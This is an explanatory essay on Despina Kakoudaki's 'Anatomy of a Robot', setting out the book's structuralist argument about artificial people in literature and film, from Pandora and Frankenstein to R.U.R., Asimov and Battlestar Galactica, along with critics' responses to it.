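# Despina Kakoudaki's "Anatomy of a Robot" (2014): argument, structure and reception

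## What does the book argue, and how is it organised?

*Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), by Despina Kakoudaki, is a study of robots, androids, cyborgs and automata in fiction. Kakoudaki teaches literature and film at American University in Washington, D.C. She took her first degree in Athens and her doctorate in comparative literature at Berkeley, then taught at Harvard before moving to Washington in 2007. She had worked on robots for years before Rutgers University Press published the book. Her curriculum vitae, *Despina Kakoudaki CV 2020*, lists an essay on pin-ups and cyborgs from 2000 and a 2009 lecture called "Are Robots Real?"

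Kakoudaki argues that stories about people who are built rather than born help their audiences work out who counts as a person. The book's subtitle, *Literature, Cinema, and the Cultural Work of Artificial People*, refers to this as "cultural work", meaning what a recurring figure or story does for the society that keeps telling it. Kakoudaki thinks people have to keep establishing their personhood, often through legal and political struggle. When a robot goes to court for its rights, as one of Isaac Asimov's does, readers can watch that struggle from a distance. She is much less concerned with whether anybody will ever build such a robot.

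Kakoudaki uses "artificial person" to mean an imaginary being, partly or fully humanlike, that someone has constructed and that is animated or could be. "Imaginary" excludes actual machines, however lifelike, and "constructed" excludes ghosts and most aliens. "Or could be" covers a statue before it wakes and a robot with its power off. As Swanstrom notes in *Historicizing the Human* (2015), a review for the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, the book's first illustration is an example of such an inactive figure, a frame from the film *Westworld* (1973) in which a technician works on a robot gunslinger whose detached face is lying on its chest.

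Some cases fit the definition less neatly. In The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Guest Host* (2014), a radio interview with Todd Kliman, Kakoudaki discussed HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. Neither has a humanlike body, but she said their gendered, emotional voices still strongly evoke one. Clones are also a difficult case because they grow from a cell, and she remarked that audiences find it hard to believe that anything that grows is artificial. The book still includes Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, a novel about cloned children whom the state raises as organ donors.

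Kakoudaki goes back to Pandora, whom the Greek gods assemble in Hesiod's poems, to the statue Galatea in Ovid, to the creation of Adam and to the golem, the clay man of Jewish legend. She also reads Aristotle on motion and the soul. Her modern examples include *Frankenstein*, the silent film *Metropolis*, episodes of *The Twilight Zone*, the fiction of Philip K. Dick, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *Iron Man*. She calls these stories and images, and the habits of thought that go with them, the discourse of the artificial person, and treats them as one long tradition.

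### Three premises

Kakoudaki first argues in the introduction that robot stories belong to a single tradition, centuries old. The scene at the heart of many of them, in which lifeless material comes to life, is ancient, even though robots usually stand for the future. In older versions a god or an incantation animates the material; in newer ones, electricity or some other technology does. "It's not even about modernity," Kakoudaki said in American University's *We, Robot*, an interview from the summer the book came out. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, she said that one of the puzzles that started the project was how something so old and so settled in human culture could also represent the future.

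Kakoudaki's next premise is that the most stereotyped features of robot stories show how those stories work. Again and again, the robot wakes up as an adult, lacks a sense of humour, serves, rebels and wishes it were human. These features are revealing because storytellers keep them while changing the setting, the science and the special effects. Kakoudaki largely focuses on these clichés, whereas a critic who prizes originality would dismiss them and look for exceptional texts.

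The last premise is the contentious one. Kakoudaki argues that artificial people are powerful because they are unreal, and that the prospect of real robots arriving soon has little to do with it. On the radio she explained that she avoids describing them as imitations of humans because that vocabulary turns every story into a contest over who will replace whom. She prefers to call them analogies, symbolic experiments or a kind of modelling. In her example, it is very easy to tell a robot that it isn't human because it has no sense of humour, but very hard to tell a person that having one is enough to make them human. Actual humans are too complicated for this test, so the story supplies a simpler being to try it on.

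The third claim, about unreality, doesn't follow from the other two. A figure could be ancient and clichéd and still draw fresh force from machines its audience has just read about in the newspaper. The age of a story pattern explains where its shape came from, but not why it frightens people in a given year. Kakoudaki therefore needs separate support for the third claim, which she seeks partly in her method and partly in a dispute with other critics.

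### The method

Swanstrom reports that Kakoudaki describes her approach as structuralist and names Vladimir Propp and Claude Lévi-Strauss as her models. Structuralists look for the underlying parts and rules that different stories share. Propp, a Russian folklorist, showed in the 1920s that a large set of Russian fairy tales uses the same short list of actions in the same order, whoever performs them. Lévi-Strauss, a French anthropologist, compared many versions of a myth to find the oppositions beneath them, such as raw and cooked or nature and culture.

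Kakoudaki opens her first chapter by listing, as Propp would, what recurs when an artificial person comes to life: an adult body, no sex, often no women or family in sight, and some visible sign, such as an opening eye, that the change has happened. Then, like Lévi-Strauss, she looks for the scene's opposite, which she identifies as childbirth. She takes the great difference between the two events as evidence of a formal relationship between them.

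*Frankenstein* resembles much older tales of animation, but Kakoudaki says this consistency is no reason to look for influence or imitation. She claims only that storytellers facing a similar question about where people come from keep arriving at scenes with a similar form.

She calls the approach transhistorical, meaning that she follows a pattern across many periods. In the American University interview she warned against reading each robot story solely as a product of its period, but she does use period explanations when they help. She told The Kojo Nnamdi Show, for instance, that the Cold War kept stories of robot uprisings going for decades longer than they might otherwise have lasted.

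The same interview has the best short case for studying the subject over a long period. Enlightenment philosophers held that reason made humans special, since animals are alive too. Once twentieth-century writers had filled their stories with robots that had only reason, the mark of the human became feeling, intuition or the body. This reversal is visible over three centuries, but a critic who looked only at the robots would conclude that humanity had always been defined by warmth. Kakoudaki expects the criterion to keep changing. Working at this scale can blur the differences between periods, and reviewers have challenged her on this.

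### Four elements, four chapters

Kakoudaki identifies four recurring elements and gives each a chapter: the artificial birth, the mechanical body, the mechanical slave and the existential cyborg. The last covers stories that use artificiality to explore what it means to be human, including those in which a character begins to suspect that he is a machine himself. The book opens with an introduction, "Robot Anatomies", and closes with a brief conclusion, "The Ends of the Human".

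The chapters on birth and on the body are mostly about ancient patterns. According to Swanstrom, the birth chapter works back from *Frankenstein* through the Renaissance physician Paracelsus to Ovid, Hesiod and Genesis, and the body chapter works back from *Iron Man* and *The Terminator* to Aristotle's theory of the soul. The chapters on slavery and on the existential cyborg discuss how modern writers have used these patterns politically. The slavery chapter runs from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, to *Battlestar Galactica*. The cyborg chapter deals mainly with anxious American stories from the years after the Second World War.

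The order of the chapters is part of the argument. By the chapter on slavery, the reader has learned that artificial people are created as adults, in bodies that someone else designed. They have no childhood and no parents to object on their behalf, which makes them very easy to own. If Kakoudaki had opened with slavery, the robot would have looked like a modern allegory with some older motifs added.

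### The quarrel with Haraway and Hayles

Kakoudaki's insistence on unreality sets her against two of the most influential writers on the subject. One is Donna Haraway (2016), whose essay *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, defines the cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism that belongs to social reality as well as to fiction. She finds cyborgs throughout science fiction, in modern medicine, which couples bodies to devices, and in modern war, citing the $84 billion that the 1984 American defence budget set aside for command, control, communications and intelligence. She argues that the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical have weakened, and that socialists and feminists should stop longing for a lost natural wholeness and make political use of the confusion. She uses the cyborg both as a description, saying we are all cyborgs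 by now, and as an "ironic political myth". Her cyborg has no origin story in the Western sense, such as the Garden of Eden.

N. Katherine Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, sets out from a passage that appalled her. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a robot surgeon stripping away a human brain layer by layer and copying the mind into a computer, where the patient wakes up just as he was before. How could someone so intelligent believe that a mind would come through this unchanged? Hayles answers with a history of cybernetics, the post-war science of control and feedback in animals and machines. Its founders, she argues, helped people to think of information as something separable from any body, and a new picture of the human being grew up around that idea. This is the posthuman, which she defines as a point of view that makes four assumptions:

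- The pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it.
- Consciousness is a late and minor by-product, and Western thinkers were wrong to make it the seat of identity.
- The body is the first prosthesis that anyone learns to use, so adding others merely continues the process.
- Human beings can join up seamlessly with intelligent machines.

Hayles describes this view without endorsing all of it, and she wants to put the body back into the picture.

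Kakoudaki objects that both Haraway and Hayles take a figure from fiction and treat it as a fact about technology. Their own words lend support to this. Haraway calls the boundary between science fiction and social reality an optical illusion. Hayles tells readers that if they picture themselves at a terminal, guessing from typed answers which of two hidden speakers is the machine, they have already become posthuman. In a later book, *My Mother Was a Computer*, Hayles concluded that the contrast between the human and the posthuman was already fading into twentieth-century history because of mobile devices, satellite networks and the spread of the internet. Since she explains the concept's ageing by changes in technology, it does look like a concept about technology.

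If the complaint is that Haraway and Hayles confused stories with machines, it seems unfair, because both combined the two deliberately. Haraway announces the cyborg's double status in her opening pages and calls her essay a myth. Hayles says that her posthuman is a point of view, and spends a chapter on Philip K. Dick's novels.

The criticism works better as a complaint about dates. If "cyborg" names a condition brought about by recent technology, its history begins with that technology and leaves out Pandora and the golem. Hayles says that the cyborg came into being, as artefact and as icon, in the years after the Second World War. Kakoudaki spends her whole first chapter arguing that artificial people come out of origin stories, which is nearly the opposite of what Haraway says about the cyborg. Haraway could reply that her cyborg is a new creature and is meant to have no ancestors. The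 disagreement would then be about whether stories about the new figure still follow the old plots, which can only be checked story by story.

### From Elektro to ASIMO

Kakoudaki shows how inviting the technological reading is by working through a history of the robot that almost anyone would find persuasive. It begins at the New York World's Fair of 1939, where Westinghouse exhibited Elektro, a seven-foot metal man that walked, smoked cigarettes and spoke using a record player. Asimov wrote his first robot story that same year. In the 1940s, cybernetics gave engineers a theory of machines that correct their own behaviour. The history ends with ASIMO, the small white walking robot that Honda unveiled in 2000, whose name sounds like a tribute to Asimov (Honda says that it stands for "Advanced Step in Innovative Mobility"). In this account, the robot develops from a fairground dummy and a fictional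 idea into a scientific theory, and then into a real walking machine, in about sixty years.

The individual facts are sound, but Kakoudaki thinks the line that joins them is misleading. It treats fictional robots as rough drafts of real ones, so the obvious question about any story becomes how close it came. The line also starts far too late. Westinghouse built Elektro to look the way fairgoers in 1939 already expected a robot to look from plays, magazines and films. And it leaves out nearly everything the stories are about, such as robots rising against their makers or asking a court to declare them persons, which ASIMO never did. According to Swanstrom, Kakoudaki's introduction charges earlier critics with a "voracious ahistoricizing", meaning that they were so intent on connecting fiction with current science that they neglected the larger histories behind the fiction.

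Kakoudaki accepts that fiction and technology affect each other. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show she granted that HAL and Samantha embody something of real technology, and that a computer to help with space travel or organise someone's life was not an unrealistic idea. She said the exaggeration lies in what it takes to make them *characters*. In *Her*, a flat, impersonal voice could have sorted the hero's email, but there would have been no film. She also expects science to change the stories. Once audiences understand that cloning produces a baby who has to grow up like anyone else, she thinks writers will no longer be able to use the ready-made adult clone as a science-fictional other.

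## How do the stories bring artificial people to life and build their bodies?

Kakoudaki's first chapter is about the moment when lifeless matter wakes up, which she calls the animating scene. Someone assembles a body, an agent such as a god's breath or an electric current acts on it, and the body moves. The movement matters because it is evidence of an agent that nobody can see. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, she pointed out that a storyteller can represent a soul only through its effect on a previously inanimate body. Electricity posed the same difficulty around 1800. The Italian anatomist Luigi Galvani had made dead frogs' legs kick by then, and a kicking leg was about the only way to show people what the new force was.

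In the oldest stories, gods bring artificial people to life. In Genesis, God forms Adam from dust and breathes into his nostrils. Hesiod's gods give Pandora her traits one at a time, including beauty and the craft of weaving. In Ovid, the sculptor Pygmalion carves a woman out of ivory and prays to Venus, then feels the ivory soften under his fingers. When the statue (later writers named her Galatea) opens her eyes, she sees her lover and the sky together. Ovid used the opening eye, which film audiences associate with mad scientists, eighteen centuries before *Frankenstein*.

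The golem story belongs with these. Kakoudaki told American University that it was probably modeled on the story of Adam. The Talmud's account of Adam's first day supports this, since he is a golem, a shapeless lump, in the second hour and gets his soul in the fourth. Kakoudaki thinks popular culture has misread the legend by casting the rabbi as an early scientist. On the radio, she said the rabbi only performs the ceremony and the power stays with God.

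The scene keeps the same structure when electricity replaces God, but who is responsible for the result changes. The rabbi borrows his power from God, whereas a scientist who has worked out the method himself has nobody above him to share the blame.

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science, reads some of the same myths differently. According to Buozis (2020), in *Review of Gods and Robots*, Mayor counts any ancient figure that was "made, not born" as a technological creation, though she expects many scholars of antiquity to reject so broad a definition. Kakoudaki's own examples partly support Mayor. Kakoudaki said on the radio that the makers of people in ancient stories use every craft the tellers knew, including sowing dragon's teeth, hammering out golden maidens and even knitting. But she sees these crafts as a vocabulary for talking about origins, including those of animals and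 stars. Her reading seems better for Pandora, at least, because although a smith god moulds Pandora from earth, Hesiod tells the story because all women descend from her.

### Victor's workshop

Mary Shelley's account of the creature's awakening is surprisingly short. At one in the morning on a wet November night, Victor Frankenstein gathers his "instruments of life" around an eight-foot body he has put together from stolen corpses. A dull yellow eye opens, the creature breathes hard, and its limbs convulse. Shelley never says what the instruments are. The bubbling liquids, the hunched assistant and the lightning come from later films.

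Kakoudaki reads the scene as an inversion of childbirth. The creature comes to life in a few seconds, on the floor in front of Victor and without a mother, whereas conception and pregnancy take nine months and happen out of sight. The scene also has a clear before and after, which is one reason film-makers have found it useful.

In *Unmaking People* (2018), an essay for the novel's bicentenary, Kakoudaki describes a second reversal. She argues that animating scenes are death scenes played backwards, in which the artificial person gradually gains the speech, awareness and movement that a dying person loses. Before modern medicine, people could watch someone die but could not watch a life begin, so a storyteller could show a beginning by reversing the ending they had seen. This also explains how the awakening can seem both instant and gradual, since it is instant compared with a pregnancy but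 slow enough to watch.

Much in *Frankenstein* supports Kakoudaki's argument. Victor looks for the origin of life by studying how corpses rot, and he finds it while considering "the change from life to death, and death to life". Kakoudaki connects this with an older belief that new life comes from decay. Paracelsus proposed to make a homunculus, a miniature man, by fermenting body fluids. She points out that this cycle never brings back the individual who died. A corpse can feed soil and plants, but it doesn't become a man again, which is what Victor wants. She also cites Shelley's journal for March 1815, soon after Shelley's first baby died. Shelley had dreamed that the baby was only cold, and that it lived after they rubbed it by the fire.

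The idea applies less well to the tradition as a whole. Pandora and Galatea were never corpses, and a still figure that opens its eyes and begins to move looks just as much like someone waking from sleep.

Kakoudaki treats Victor's reaction, when he recoils and runs away, as the second half of the scene. She calls this a "substitution of mysteries" because Victor has solved the mystery of how life begins, and a mystery about his own mind replaces it. He worked on a body for nearly two years, yet he cannot bear to look at it once it lives. His rejection unmakes the man he has made, and Kakoudaki considers it a political act as well as a psychological one.

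Kakoudaki argues that Shelley added the familiar warning against playing God to *Frankenstein* thirteen years after it was first published. In the first edition, of 1818, Victor's research is eccentric but rational, and the narration doesn't condemn it as impious. For the 1831 edition, Shelley wrote an introduction in which she called any human attempt to imitate the Creator's work frightful, and she gave Victor new speeches of remorse.

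Kakoudaki finds the same shift in the use of the word "soul". In the 1818 edition, the characters speak of the creature's soul only twice, both times to describe his character. In the 1831 edition, Victor recalls giving him "the mockery of a soul", although the procedure had not involved a soul. Life in the first edition is more like an energy that spreads through the whole body and rises and falls, in the human characters too. Robert Walton, the polar explorer who hears Victor's story, sees Victor flare up with "a feverish fire" in his eyes and then sink into apparent lifelessness. Swanstrom, who has reservations about Kakoudaki's method, found this part of the reading particularly convincing.

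Victor does give one reason for his horror in the 1818 edition, that the creature is ugly. He had chosen handsome features, but they looked horrible together. He adds, however, that the body was already ugly when it was unfinished, and that it became unbearable when its muscles and joints could move. Ugliness therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Kakoudaki's puzzle narrows to why the movement is so terrible.

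### Born adult, or unable to grow?

Because the scene replaces pregnancy with an instant, the artificial person has no childhood. The creature is as new to the world as any baby and has to learn to speak, but he is already eight feet tall. Kakoudaki regards adult birth as one of the oldest and most consistent features of these stories. It also means that an artificial person can be put to work the day it wakes.

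Clones are a good test of the rule, because a real clone would have to be born and grow up. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, Kakoudaki discussed *The Island* (2005), a film in which a company keeps adult clones until customers need their organs. She thought film-makers were stumped by the need to show a clone growing up. Centuries of stories had taught audiences to recognise an artificial person by its ready-made adult body, so they would not recognise a growing child as artificial. The clones in Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* do have a childhood, which fills much of the novel, and a reader can go many pages without thinking of them as artificial.

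Kakoudaki treats artificial children, who look like a more direct objection, as rare. She acknowledges David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). A couple take him in while their son is in a coma, then abandon him in a forest when the son recovers. Kakoudaki told American University that the parents appear to distinguish sharply between the two boys but have really been treating them as interchangeable. They needed a child and weren't particular about which kind. On her reading, David's fate shows that the human son's position was precarious too.

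These children are more common than "rare" suggests, and some are famous, including Pinocchio and Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics. It would be more accurate to say that artificial people do not grow, and that most of them are adults because adulthood is the most useful stage to be fixed at. The fairy tells Pinocchio that puppets never grow. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son and gets rid of him on discovering that he will stay the same size. David doesn't age either. Kakoudaki's remark about clones, that people can hardly believe in the artificiality of something that develops, also fits this rule. The amended rule covers her exceptions and changes her argument very little.

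### The mechanical body

The second chapter moves from how artificial people wake to what they are made of. Their bodies are usually made of separate parts or layers, such as the limbs Victor Frankenstein stitches together or a metal skeleton under skin. On the radio, Kakoudaki called the robot's body a fantasy of control, with replaceable parts and usually no fluids, "nothing smelly, nothing gooey". She contrasted it with the zombie, whose flesh and bones are exposed and who has no self-control.

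People have long used machines to explain living bodies, even though the two can sound like opposites. Aristotle compared the lungs to a smith's bellows. *Aristotle on the Lung and the Bellows–Lungs Analogy (2023)* discusses a passage in which he also preserves some lines by Empedocles, a poet and philosopher of the previous century, who modelled breathing on the clepsydra, a vessel for drawing up liquid. Elsewhere Aristotle compared an animal's movements to those of automatic puppets, in which released cables made the pegs knock against one another. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained the eye as a camera obscura, a dark chamber where light from a small opening casts an upside-down image on the far wall. Later that century Giovanni Borelli analysed the arm as a lever worked by muscles.

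These comparisons only partly fit Kakoudaki's long view. The habit of making them is ancient, but each one was possible only once its device existed, as with the comparison of the eye to a camera obscura. Technology seems to have more influence here than in the animating scene, where either a spell or a battery can bring the body to life.

In this chapter, Kakoudaki draws mainly on Aristotle's theory of the soul, known as hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. Aristotle held that the soul is the form of a living body, meaning the organisation and abilities that make it a living thing of its particular kind. Plato, by contrast, had treated the soul as something that comes from a higher realm and is at odds with the body it occupies. In Aristotle's example, if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and an eye that can no longer see is an eye in name only, like one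 carved in stone. On this account, it makes no sense to ask where the sight was before it entered the eye.

As Swanstrom summarises the chapter, Kakoudaki uses this theory to explain ideas about vitality and motion that persist in modern stories of artificial people. The theory seems to appeal to her because it treats the soul as a matter of how a body is organised and what it can do, which makes it a real question whether a machine that moves and responds has one. If a soul had to be added to matter from outside, a machine would simply be a body that never received one, the opposite of a living one. An audience can feel that a robot getting to its feet might be alive without needing a theory of spirits.

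Aristotle himself would not have gone so far. In his other example, he says that if an axe were a natural body, its soul would be its ability to chop. But an axe has no source of movement and rest within itself, he says, so it is not a natural body and has no soul. Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, asks whether automata threaten this sharp distinction between artificial and living things, a question that would hardly arise if Aristotle had thought the two continuous. His theory can therefore loosen the opposition between body and machine only if the reader drops his distinction.

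Aristotle's view also fits the animating scene rather badly. The scene usually begins with a complete body that lacks only life. For Aristotle that is close to impossible, because a body with no capacity for life is a body in name only, just as a stone eye is an eye in name only. A finished body waiting for life fits Plato better. Kakoudaki's reading of the 1818 *Frankenstein*, in which life is dispersed through the body, avoids the problem for that novel, but it remains for Adam, who receives his breath from outside.

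Kakoudaki's two main film examples are Tony Stark in *Iron Man* (2008), a man inside a machine, and the Terminator in the 1984 film, a machine inside what looks like a man. They appear to be mirror images, although Stark also has a machine in his chest that keeps shrapnel away from his heart. A stranger could not tell from either one's outline what is underneath. Kakoudaki told American University that the early scenes of *The Terminator* show a range of abusive and murderous behaviour that looks human for a while. The audience learns only afterwards that a machine was responsible.

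In *Terminator 2* (1991), another machine of the same model protects a boy, John Connor, who teaches it slang, including "Hasta la vista, baby". Kakoudaki writes that it then seems to be "finally doing some proper thinking". The machine could calculate perfectly well from the start, but viewers credit it with a mind when it picks up a child's way of talking. People can also envy machines. Kakoudaki suggested that audiences like Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, partly because they sometimes wish they felt nothing either.

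At the end of her radio interview in July 2014, Kakoudaki said that cars and houses were becoming smart, and that "smart objects could be objects all day long and still be smart". She therefore predicted that reason and responsiveness would stop separating people from machines, and that embodiment, living as an organic body, would do so instead.

As a forecast about stories, this already had a problem in 2014, because writers had been giving artificial people organic bodies since *Frankenstein* at the latest. Victor's creature is made of flesh, Čapek's original robots are made of a synthetic living substance, and the Cylons in the later *Battlestar Galactica* can have children with humans. If an organic body were enough to count as human, all of them would qualify. Anyone who wanted to exclude them would have to ask how they got their bodies and whether they had ever been children.

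## Why are robots so often slaves, and what do their stories say about who is a person?

In "Unmaking People" (2018), Kakoudaki traces many of the jobs that artificial people do in science fiction (labourer, soldier, servant, sex worker, perfect wife) to the fact that they wake up as adults. They can start work the same day, without anyone having to bring them up, and they never get the protection that a society owes its children. Their adult bodies are also usually male or female, often to an exaggerated degree, so writers tend to give them the work traditionally assigned to that sex.

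Adult birth makes artificial people available for work, but it can't fully explain why they are so often slaves. Pandora also arrives as an adult, yet the gods make her to punish men, not to serve them. Still, the link between artificial people and servitude is old. In *A Soul Begins With the Gnashing of Teeth*, a master's thesis on robot fiction, Kwakkel (2024) notes that Homer describes the inventions of the smith god Hephaestus in words he otherwise uses only for the labour of slaves. Aristotle thought slavery could end only if tools could do their work by themselves.

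In her third chapter, Kakoudaki argues that modern robot stories also draw on the history of slavery in the Americas. She told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that ancient slavery usually resulted from circumstances such as war or debt, and could end. The slavery of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries was hereditary and racist. A robot's slavery is closer to the later kind, because what it is makes it a slave from its first moment. In a line Kwakkel quotes, Kakoudaki writes that a robot's "ontological state" (the kind of thing it is) "maps perfectly with a political state".

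Kakoudaki said on the radio that no human being has ever been created as a programmable slave. She suspects that the ideal robot servant expresses a wish for a slave whom nobody could emancipate. This makes comparing robots to slaves risky for a writer who opposes slavery. Apologists for American slavery claimed that some people were slaves by nature, and at the start of most robot stories that is true of the robots. The writer then has to undo this premise, usually through a revolt or a lawsuit.

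### *R.U.R.*

The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour of serfs, and The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces it to a Slavic root meaning "slave". Karel Čapek first thought of calling his artificial workers *laboři*, from the Latin for labour, before his brother Josef suggested "robot". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, serfdom ended in Bohemia only in 1848 and was still within living memory when Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920.

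The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes workers out of a synthetic living substance on a remote island. A visitor, Helena Glory, takes the director's secretary, Sulla, for a woman. The director, Domin, insists that Sulla is a robot. He offers to have her cut open to prove it, and Sulla doesn't object.

Years later the robots revolt worldwide. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned the instructions for making robots, who can't reproduce on their own, and Alquist fails to rediscover the method. Then he finds two robots, Primus and one also named Helena, who each offer to die in the other's place. He sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

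Kakoudaki reads Čapek's robots as oppressed workers in a Marxist and socialist sense. According to Kwakkel, she also sees an allusion to the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people overthrew their French masters. On the radio she went further, saying that the idea of a robot slave always returns to the traumas of historical slavery and their lasting effects.

Some details of the play support her. Kwakkel, partly following the scholar Kanta Dihal, notes that many of the robots have classical names, as enslaved Africans often did, and that the managers call them merchandise. The managers also say that robots feel no pain. Defenders of slavery said much the same of Black people, and Kwakkel suspects the managers are wrong too. The factory's physiologist blames the revolt on the pain nerves he gave some robots, but many of the rebels never received them.

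"Always" is still too strong, because the play is at least as much about factory work as about slavery, and not everyone in its early audiences sided with the robots. Kwakkel reports that some American critics in the 1920s took it as a warning about workers who would destroy a civilisation they couldn't run. The *New York Times* reviewer connected it with a book by Lothrop Stoddard, who feared what he called racial impoverishment. A story about a slave revolt can preserve the masters' memory of slavery, including their fear, as easily as it can preserve the slaves' memory.

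### Metalfacing

Kakoudaki calls the use of metal robots to stand in for oppressed people "metalfacing", a term she models on blackface, in which white performers darkened their skin to play caricatures of Black people. A robot's metal surface can work like skin colour in a racist society, showing at a glance who is supposed to serve. This lets a writer depict segregation or a struggle for rights without naming a race. Kakoudaki says the robot can represent race or ethnicity because of its "objecthood". That makes it a flexible stand-in, since many groups have had to live as other people's property or tools, though critics have asked whether it is too flexible.

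The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* aren't metal, and nothing visible distinguishes them from humans, so Domin has to tell Helena which is which, and she has trouble believing him. Robots became mostly mechanical in the popular imagination during the 1920s and 1930s, as people began to worry that machines would take their jobs.

Readers can also miss the racial meaning. In SFcrowsnest's *Anatomy Of A Robot by Despina Kakoudaki (book review)*, Geoff Willmetts recalls that he never thought of Black labour when he first read Asimov's robot stories, and that most of those robots never raised the question of rights. Their silence is weak evidence against Kakoudaki, because an owner would imagine a servant who never asks for anything. His experience suggests that if these stories carry a memory of slavery, they can do so without readers noticing.

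### Andrew Martin's two hundred years

Andrew Martin, the hero of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), is a household robot with a gift for carving wood. His owners let him keep part of what his carvings earn, and he uses the money to buy his freedom, which a court upholds. He starts to wear clothes, and after two young men order him to take himself apart, he campaigns for a law to protect robots. He also moves into a humanlike body and designs artificial organs for himself and for human patients.

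Asimov wrote the story for the bicentennial of the United States. Kakoudaki connects the way Andrew has to win his rights one at a time to the history of civil rights. She told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that he comes to represent a 200-year-old promise of emancipation that was still contested in 1976.

She also points out that Andrew's body becomes more human as his legal position improves, though the story emphasises this less. He needs both changes to be declared a man. Even when he has his freedom and new organs, the authorities refuse because his brain could last for ever, so he has a surgeon alter it to fail slowly. The world's president signs the declaration on Andrew's two-hundredth anniversary, and Andrew dies soon afterwards. Kakoudaki concludes that legal emancipation never fully separates from a much older, intuitive recognition of other people by their bodies.

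An odd lawsuit in the story both supports and complicates her point. Andrew's lawyers argue that a man with an artificial heart is no longer human and so has no right to collect his debts. They lose on purpose, and as broadly as possible, so that the courts will rule that a person with artificial parts is still human. But the ruling doesn't make Andrew human. He is still a robot after fitting the organs he invented, even though a man could fill his body with them and still be a man. So people in the story do care about bodies, but they apply that standard only to the newcomer.

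This is a rather bleak allegory of civil rights, because Andrew wins equality by making himself as much like the people who excluded him as he can, and their final requirement is that he die.

### Wives and sons

In the 2018 essay, Kakoudaki pairs Andrew with the women of the 1975 film *The Stepford Wives*, in which husbands in a Connecticut suburb replace their wives with obedient mechanical copies. Andrew goes from object to person, while the wives undergo the reverse, which she calls de-animation. The term means turning a person into an object or treating them as one.

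Nobody has brought a statue to life, but people have repeatedly reduced other people to property. Kakoudaki therefore proposes as a general rule that stories about making people also contain the memory of unmaking them. The essay credits the book's third chapter with the link to slavery. The book had already described Victor Frankenstein's rejection of his creature as a de-animation, and the essay extends this idea to the whole tradition.

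In Stepford, each wife dies and a machine takes her place at home, so no woman literally turns into an object. The horrible part is how little her husband thinks he has lost, which suggests that he already saw her as a set of services.

Kakoudaki's remark to American University about *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* applies here too: "The artificial person actually reveals how endangered the real person was." By the time the human son in that film comes home, the robot David has been filling his role as a son.

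### "Then I must be"

The book's fourth chapter is about characters who, unlike Andrew, don't know what they are. It opens with Philip K. Dick's story "Impostor" (1953), in which Spence Olham works on a weapons project during a war with aliens. A security officer arrests him and tells him that the real Olham is dead, and that he is a robot containing a bomb that a certain phrase will set off. Olham remembers his whole life and is sure this is a mistake. He escapes and leads his pursuers to a crashed alien ship, where they find a body that seems to be the robot's. Then one of them notices a knife in it. Olham begins to say that if this is Olham, then he must be something else, and those words trigger the bomb.

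Swanstrom calls the story an excellent example of paranoia and reports that Kakoudaki links it to others in which a person's sense of self breaks down, such as E.T.A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), whose hero falls in love with an automaton, and Clifford Simak's "Good Night, Mr. James" (1951), whose hero discovers that he is a duplicate. Although Kakoudaki distrusts period explanations, she told American University that American science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s was full of anti-communist suspicion and racially tinged fear of others, and that Dick wrote in that tradition. Olham's arrest fits it, because he is investigated for disloyalty and cannot know whether he is loyal.

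According to the 2018 essay's summary of the fourth chapter, Kakoudaki concludes from such stories that a character who discovers she is artificial becomes more self-aware than she was under the delusion that she was human. Rachael in *Blade Runner* (1982), for example, learns that her childhood memories belong to someone else. Sharon Valerii, a pilot in the later *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), meets identical copies of herself and learns that she is a Cylon, one of the humanlike machines at war with humanity. Soon afterwards she shoots her commander.

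Kakoudaki calls this an aggressive interpretation of Descartes, who found that he could doubt everything except that he was thinking and therefore existed. Olham illustrates how little that guarantees, because he can be certain that he exists and still be completely wrong about what he is.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about artificiality. Anyone who replaces a false belief about themselves with a true one gains self-knowledge, whether they turn out to be human or machine. In *Ex Machina* (2015), which Kakoudaki discusses in the same essay, a young man called Caleb begins to suspect that he is a machine and cuts his arm open to check. He bleeds, and he too learns something about himself. Rachael and Sharon differ from him because they have to live with an answer that changes how everyone else may treat them, which Olham has no chance to do.

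Later stories often let the characters carry on after the discovery. By the end of *Battlestar Galactica*, humans and Cylons have allied and settled on a planet together, where, as Kakoudaki put it, the question is whether someone knows how to cook. On the radio she gave *Elysium* (2013) as another sign of the change, because its main conflict is between rich and poor humans, and the robots help whoever has the authority to command them. She thinks a being's nature no longer decides which side it is on. According to Swanstrom, Kakoudaki uses the chapter to look for an idea of the self that could survive this sort of threat, and she concludes that whatever people imagine an artificial person to be is "what we know or suspect that we are".

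### What Frankenstein's creature complains about

"Unmaking People" traces this distinction between what someone is and how others treat them back to *Frankenstein*. Kakoudaki argues that the creature suffers because people reject him, not because he is artificial. Victor can't separate the two. He keeps returning to the fact that he made the creature, as though that settled how to treat him, and he fears that any children the creature had would be "a race of devils". Kakoudaki compares this with racist thinking, which also presents exclusion as the natural result of what someone is. The creature complains about loneliness and abuse. He says he was good until misery made him a fiend, and that Victor could still put this right.

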